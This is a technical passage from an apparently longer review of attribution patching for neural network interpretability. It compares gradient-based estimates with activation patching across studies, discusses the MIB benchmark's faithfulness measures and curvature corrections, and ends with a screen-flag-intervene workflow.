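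The method assumes that the estimates are roughly normally distributed and that the effects of components approximately add up. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for n is off by p times the sum of n's interactions with the others. With p = 0.1 and interactions totalling 0.5, the bias is 0.05, as large as the estimated effect in the example. Smaller subsets reduce this bias, but each component then appears in fewer of them.

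After correcting attribution patching's estimates for saturation and cancellation, Kramár and colleagues applied the bound to the components ranked outside the top 1,024. In one case they found the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, averaged over many prompts, they found no large miss, and the bound kept tightening as they sampled more subsets. This second check took far less computation than patching the top 1,024 components on every prompt pair.

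### Scores for one intervention, tested on another

A score can estimate the effect of one intervention well and another poorly. Suppose two connections carry signals of 2 and 1, and the output's derivative with respect to each signal is 3. Cutting the first connection should lower the output by 6, and cutting the second should lower it by 3. But if their average signals on other inputs are 1.8 and 0, replacing the first signal with its average should lower the output by only 0.6, while replacing the second should still lower it by 3, which reverses the ranking.

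Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured how much this matters in a model of fruit fly motion vision. The model is a recurrent network with 604 connections between cell types, few enough to intervene on every one. Dhawan used ten trained versions of the model and two behaviours: the response to a moving grating, and the reversed response to a grating whose contrast flips as it moves.

The table compares the first-order gradient estimate, which is the same calculation as attribution patching, with the effects of three separate interventions on each connection: cutting it, replacing its signal with an average from other stimuli, and replacing its signal with the one from the other behaviour. AUROC here measures how well the estimate ranks the 20 connections with the largest effects above the others.

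| Score built for | Intervention tested | Rank correlation, normal grating | Rank correlation, flipping grating | AUROC | Top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | Cutting | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 50% |
| Cutting | Average signal | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 49% |
| Average signal | Average signal | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 66% |
| Cutting | Other behaviour's signal | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 48% |
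| Other behaviour's signal | Other behaviour's signal | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 57% |

Using the wrong score almost eliminated the rank correlation but barely affected the AUROC. The AUROC measures only how well the score ranks the 20 most important connections above the other 584, while the correlation depends on the order of all 604. The correlation was also only 0.13 among connections in the measured top 100, so noise among connections that hardly matter doesn't fully explain the low value. Even the best-matched score's top 20 included only about 13 of the true top 20.

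Dhawan concludes that effect sizes are meaningful only for the intervention a score was built for. The calculation above supports this. The experiment directly supports a weaker claim, that the full ranking depends on the intervention, because a rank correlation doesn't measure effect sizes.

Integrated gradients did worse than the first-order estimate. For the average-signal intervention, their rank correlations were 0.565 and 0.385, even when Dhawan matched the path to the intervention. The path changed all 604 connections together, while each measured effect came from changing only one, so Dhamdhere and colleagues' warning applies here too.

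### When single effects are the wrong standard

Even knowing each connection's individual effect exactly may not reveal which connections are enough to produce a behaviour. Dhawan kept only the highest-ranked connections, cut the rest, and checked whether the fly model still responded correctly to at least six of eight clips. When connections were ranked by their measured effects, the model needed a median of 320 connections. Ranking by integrated gradients gave the same median, while ranking by the first-order estimate required all 604. Most of the difficulty therefore remains even without estimation error in the individual effects.

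Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, attributes a failure of gradient scores to components that can substitute for one another. Ye trained four-layer transformers with 20 components (16 attention heads and four multilayer perceptrons) to reverse or sort sequences of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer sequences. Ye measured a component's effect by replacing its output with the average output and recording the loss of accuracy.

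The rank correlation between the gradient score and this effect averaged 0.72 over nine training runs for reversal and 0.27 over ten runs for sorting. One sorting run had a correlation of zero and another had −0.18. Replacing outputs with zero instead of their averages gave similar correlations, 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

This study scores each component by the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the component's weights, adjusted for the number of weights. This differs from both gradient-times-activation and attribution patching. If a component turns an input u into an output v = Wu, and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to v, then the weight gradient on one example has size |g| · |u|, while gradient-times-activation is the dot product g · v. When g = (1, 0) and v = (0, 5), gradient-times-activation is zero, but the weight gradient is nonzero because u must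 be nonzero to produce v. The poor correlation on sorting is therefore evidence against ranking components by weight gradients, but it doesn't show how well attribution patching would have done.

Ye found that components with large gradients often had little effect individually. On the sorting task, removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. The right comparison for the joint loss is the sum of the individual losses. For two components, that sum would be 6.2 points, and the joint loss would be about seven times as large. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure uses the average loss per component instead of the sum.

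The joint loss is still much larger than the individual losses suggest, so these components matter as a group, as backup attention heads do. This changes how to interpret the low correlation. Ye treats the components' high scores as an overvaluation, which is fair if the aim is to predict the effect of removing one component at a time.

### A benchmark based on joint changes

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests rankings by changing many components at once. A method ranks a model's components or connections, and the benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones and replaces the rest with their values on another prompt. It covers indirect-object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions, on models ranging from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

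The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where m is the difference between two answers' logits, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections.

Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to mask did better than the other approaches. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists the two best attribution methods as attribution patching of connections and a version based on integrated gradients. These results show that attribution rankings are useful for selecting circuits, but the benchmark doesn't compare the estimate for a component with the effect of patching that component alone.

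*Matryoshka attribution* learns a ranking of components by training on circuits of many sizes. On the benchmark's public test set, this ranking did significantly better than individual patching, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. Individual patching measures the effect of each component exactly, but it does not measure how components act together. *Matryoshka attribution* optimizes their joint result directly.

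#### How the benchmark treats signs

MIB has two measures because researchers may or may not want a circuit to include components that work against the correct answer. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so it rewards circuits that favour the correct answer as strongly as possible. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalizes any departure from the full model's behaviour.

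Suppose components A, B and C contribute +3, +1 and −2 to the logit difference, and their effects add up to the full model's total of 2. Ranking by signed score and by absolute score gives different two-component circuits:

| Ranking | Components kept | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed score | A and B | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Absolute score | A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The signed ranking does better on CPR, and the absolute ranking does better on CMD. If a method gave C a score of +2, the absolute ranking would stay the same, but the signed ranking would place C above B and lose its advantage on CPR.

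*Matryoshka attribution* notes that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits, so a random ranking can score about 0.25 just from the rise in faithfulness between half the components and all of them. Circuits with at most 10% of the components account for only about a tenth of the range over which the area is measured.

A high CPR can also mean that a circuit behaves quite differently from the full model. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. On the official leaderboard, Matryoshka attribution averages 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95, so their circuits must often favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. Such a score is evidence that a method finds components that support the answer, but not that its circuits reproduce the full model's balance of positive and negative effects.

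## Can the errors be detected or corrected without running every intervention?

A researcher who suspects that attribution patching has misjudged a component can measure its actual effect with one patched forward pass, but it is hard to know which of several thousand components to suspect. Second derivatives can help because they measure how quickly the slope changes, and attribution patching is inaccurate when the slope at the clean run doesn't hold all the way between the clean and patched activations.

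### The curvature term

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang derive the error for one component whose activation changes from a to a + δ. Let m(t) be the metric after a fraction t of that change, with the other inputs to the calculation fixed. The true effect is m(1) − m(0), and attribution patching estimates it as m′(0), the slope at the start. Taylor's theorem adds the next term:

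m(1) − m(0) = m′(0) + ½·m″(0) + remainder = ∇M·δ + ½·δᵀHδ + remainder.

Here M is the metric as a function of the activation, and ∇M and H are its gradient and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), both evaluated at a. The error is therefore the curvature term, ½·δᵀHδ, plus a remainder. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance between a and a + δ, the remainder is at most L·‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. Halving the change divides the curvature term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight, so curvature accounts for most of the error when the change is small.

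Adding the curvature term corrects the estimate. In the query-key product 20·X² from earlier, taking X from 3 to 0 gives a first-order estimate of −360. The second derivative is 40, so the curvature term is ½·40·3² = 180. The corrected estimate of −180 is exact because the function's third derivative is zero.

The full Hessian of a large activation would take too long to compute, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. The software computes the gradient in a first backward pass and keeps a record of that calculation. It then takes the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiates the result with respect to a, which gives Hδ. The dot product of Hδ with δ gives the curvature term. On Pythia-410M, the procedure took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching.

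The second derivatives have to cover everything between the patched activation and the metric. For neurons, Zhang and Wang also tried using only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, but this produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Across three model families, the full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it.

A simpler remedy is to patch a neuron's output, after the nonlinearity, instead of its input, as Kramár and colleagues do. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% for neuron inputs and 4.3% for neuron outputs. The curvature correction reduced the error for inputs only to 11.7%.

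### Why one step may not be enough

The correction uses only derivatives at the clean activation, so it may miss changes in slope away from that point. In the running example, moving the ReLU's input from 2 to −1 lowers y by 6, but the estimated change is −9. The second derivative at 2 is zero, so the correction does not reduce the error of 3. Zhang and Wang's derivation excludes kinks like the ReLU's at 0 by requiring continuous second derivatives. The smooth activation functions in many language models meet this condition.

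A saturated smooth function can cause the same problem. In the attention example, the difference between two scores went from 8 to −2 and the attention weight fell by 0.88, while the gradient predicted a fall of 0.003. Adding the curvature term increases the predicted fall to only 0.020.

To reduce the error, Zhang and Wang split the change into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and the curvature at the start of each. This makes the bound on each step's remainder K³ times smaller, so the bound on the total over all K steps is K² times smaller. With five steps, the predicted fall in the attention weight is 0.95, which is 8% too large.

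They tested this on attention heads by patching each head exactly and comparing the results with the estimates. Their main measure is the average absolute error for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of the true effects. If effects range from −1 to 4 and the average error is 1, the measure is 20%. Plain attribution patching had an error between about 15% and 69% in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task. The table shows some of the results, with integrated gradients computed separately for each head.

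| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

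On the indirect-object task, the correction removed most of the error in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, because the changes in activation were too large for derivatives at the starting point to be informative. Using five steps avoided that increase but improved little on the uncorrected estimate. On factual recall, neither method helped much.

The remaining errors are puzzling because averaging a head's gradient along its own path should converge on the exact effect as the number of points grows. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, however, the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35, so a shortage of points can't explain it. This also weakens Zhang and Wang's claim to beat integrated gradients with 3.5 times less computation. They compare their 18.0% error with the 35-point result, but the ten-point error was lower than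 both. With equal computation, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the five-step correction was more accurate on the other two.

### Flagging unreliable estimates

The curvature term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score, which is higher for less reliable estimates:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|∇M·δ|).

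A score R near 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. One GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765 but an estimate of 0.174, so it ranked 7th by effect and 27th by estimate. The curvature term was 0.230, which gives R = 0.230/0.174 = 1.32, and the corrected estimate of 0.404 moved the head up to 12th. The actual error was 3.4 times the estimate, so R correctly indicated a large error but understated its size.

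On 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all estimates. It caught 89% of those that were off by more than half (the recall), but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad (the precision). Out of 1,000 estimates, it would flag 400, of which 144 would be bad, and miss about 18 bad ones among the other 600. The score is therefore better at ruling out large errors than at identifying them.

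The threshold doesn't carry over between experiments. A threshold of 0.3 flagged only 7% of components in a different test on the same model, and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. A researcher would have to calibrate it on a few exact patches.

Dividing by the estimate also creates false alarms. A component with an estimate of 0.001 and a curvature term of 0.002 gets a score of 2, but neither number matters if the important effects are around 1. When the estimate is close to zero, the curvature term is more informative than the score. It can reveal some false negatives from cancellation, where the estimate is tiny but the slopes along the separate paths are changing quickly. It misses components behind an inactive ReLU, because all the derivatives there are zero.

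#### What the correction costs

Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the flagged components. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, with a threshold of 0.1, this gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. But computing R already requires the curvature term, which can then correct the estimate with one addition. Flagging therefore saves computation only if the next step is more demanding, such as a five-step correction or an exact patch.

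The cost of the curvature term depends on whether one calculation can serve every component. Zhang and Wang describe a version that handles all components together in two backward passes per prompt. If δ contains the changes to all of them, though, the result for component i is

½·Σj δiᵀHijδj,

which includes its interactions with every other component. Take the metric M = a·b, with a and b both falling from 1 to 0. Removing a alone lowers M by 1, and the first-order estimate of −1 is exact. The batched calculation adds ½ and changes the estimate to −½.

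Isolating a's own curvature requires changing only a and running two backward passes for that component. Activation patching measures the component's effect exactly with one forward pass. The batched version may still be good enough for choosing which components to check, but patching is the better way to correct their estimates.

### Changing the backward pass

Other methods use as little compute as attribution patching but replace the gradient with something that better reflects a large change. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) use coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. The method still multiplies the difference between the two activations by a number from one backward pass, but that pass treats parts of the network as constants. Edin and colleagues make some of the same changes in Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM).

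| Operation | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | holds the divisor constant | holds the divisor constant |
| Softmax in attention | holds the attention weights constant | differentiates a softmax with temperature 2 |
| Query times key | passes nothing back | halves the gradient |
| Attention weight times value | passes the full gradient to the value | halves the gradient |
| Gate inside a feed-forward layer | halves the gradient | halves the gradient |
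| Smooth activation function | uses output divided by input | uses the ordinary slope |

The last row can make a large difference. The activation function GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −0.75, that probability is 0.227 and the output is −0.17, but the slope is almost zero. Setting x to zero raises the output by 0.17. The gradient predicts almost no change, while RelP holds the 0.227 constant and predicts 0.75 · 0.227 = 0.17. RelP's prediction is exact only when the replacement value is zero. If the patch sets x to 1, the output rises by 1.01 and RelP predicts 0.40, which is still much closer than the gradient's prediction.

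Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts with the two names swapped. For the outputs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did clearly better on the residual stream, but its gains for attention outputs were smaller. These correlations support using RelP to rank components, but not to measure their effects.

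The gains for feed-forward layers matter because gradient methods seem to be weakest there. When *Matryoshka attribution* compared its learned rankings with those of poorly performing gradient methods, the rankings differed for feed-forward layers but not for attention heads.

RelP holds the attention weights constant, so no relevance passes back through queries and keys. A component that affects the answer only by changing which positions a later head attends to therefore gets a score of zero. GIM does pass relevance back through queries and keys, and its higher temperature makes the gradient less likely to vanish. In the earlier example with attention weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the higher temperature about doubles the gradient for the first score, from 0.0098 to 0.021, but the joint effect was 25 times what the two single removals suggested.

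In a separate test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues searched Pythia-70M for the sparse autoencoder features that make a verb agree with its subject. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, using only one backward pass.

### Two tests of GIM that disagree

On the public test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, GIM averaged 2.13 on CPR, which rewards circuits that favour the correct answer. Plain attribution patching of connections averaged 0.93, and the best version with integrated gradients averaged 1.56. On CMD, which rewards circuits for matching the full model, GIM was only about as good as integrated gradients. Because they computed CMD from absolute scores, Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling positive scores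 from negative ones. *Matryoshka attribution* has since done much better than GIM on this benchmark by learning its rankings.

Zhang and Wang's test of single heads gave the opposite result. GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the error rose from 18.1% to 54.7%. GIM also identified fewer of the most important heads in 17 of 18 comparisons, so its errors weren't only in the size of the estimated effects.

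Much of this disagreement arises because the benchmark replaces many components at once, while the single-head test replaces one. For example, when both factors in the product a·b fall from 1 to 0, halving the gradient gives each factor a score of ½. These scores add up to the effect of removing both factors, but each is half the effect of removing that factor alone.

GIM's other changes also favour joint effects. A single patch changes the normalization divisor and causes the softmax to move attention to other positions. GIM leaves out or weakens these responses because they make a component look dispensable when other components can compensate for it, but a method that predicts the effects of single patches has to include them.

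Comparing the two papers supports this explanation. Zhang and Wang also ran their five-step correction on the benchmark, using curvature computed separately for each connection. Their figures for plain attribution patching mostly agree with those of Edin and colleagues, so comparing the CPR scores is reasonable.

| Model and task | Plain attribution patching | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
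| GPT-2, indirect object | 1.19 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.27 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.28 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.43 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

The five-step correction is better at predicting the effects of single patches, but at finding circuits GIM matches it on one task and beats it on the other five, with a single backward pass. Correcting single effects helps to find circuits, since the correction improved on plain attribution patching in every row, but it isn't the most direct way to find them.

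This explanation is incomplete. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, with 20 prompts and a different error measure, GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, so the result for single heads may depend on whether the test looks at typical heads or the strongest five. GIM's halving is also a rough correction, even for joint effects. If X falls from 3 to 2 in the product 20·X², the true drop is 100, the plain estimate is 120 and the halved estimate is 60. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that one component's output may affect the query much more than the key, so dividing by two may be too much.

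### Shared paths and learned corrections

EAP-IG applies integrated gradients to attribution patching of connections. It moves all the activations along one shared path, which keeps it practical for large models. Separate ten-step paths for the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 days on one GPU for a whole task. Scores from a shared path also reflect changes in other components, so Zhang and Wang treat them as measuring something other than the effect of one patch. EAP-GP, another method for finding circuits, is designed to address saturation, and Zhang and Wang list it among the rules that make the resulting circuits more faithful.

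Guided-AP patches a small number of components exactly, learns the systematic errors in their estimates, and uses those errors to correct the estimates of other components, including those on other prompts. The simplest version would double all the estimates in a layer if exact patches showed that they are usually half the true size. Such a correction can work only if the estimates of the unmeasured components are wrong in the same way as those of the measured ones. An unusual head, perhaps one whose attention has saturated on one prompt, would still need its own patch.

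### Screen, flag, intervene

None of these methods is accurate enough to replace interventions, but they can reduce the number a researcher has to run. Attribution patching is a good first screen, with neurons patched at their outputs and the query-key fix applied to attention. For finding a circuit, GIM or RelP can give a second ranking with the same number of passes, and components that rank high on either list belong on the shortlist for intervention.

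The researcher then adds to the shortlist any components whose estimates are small but suspect. A batched curvature calculation takes two backward passes per prompt. For components with estimates near zero, the absolute size of the curvature is a safer guide than the ratio R. The researcher then runs exact patching on every component on the shortlist.

Patching a random sample of the remaining components tests whether the screen has failed, including in ways that derivatives can't detect. If 300 randomly chosen components all have small effects, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rest have large ones. Among 10,000 components, almost 100 could still have large effects, and if only one did, the sample would probably miss it. The subset-sampling bound of Kramár and colleagues covers every remaining component, but it relies on their effects being roughly additive.

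In the earlier example with 10,000 components and 100 prompt pairs, patching every component took a million forward passes. Patching a shortlist of 200 and a random sample of 300 takes 50,000, and the initial screen adds very little to that. To support a claim that the shortlisted components work together, the researcher also has to patch them all at once, which adds one forward pass per prompt pair.

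These checks should use ordinary activation patching, which copies activations without any training. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that an intervention trained to produce a large effect can exaggerate what the network does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on movie reviews, they trained a single direction within the last state before the output. Replacing the state only along that direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state, because the rest of the state pushed the answer the other way.
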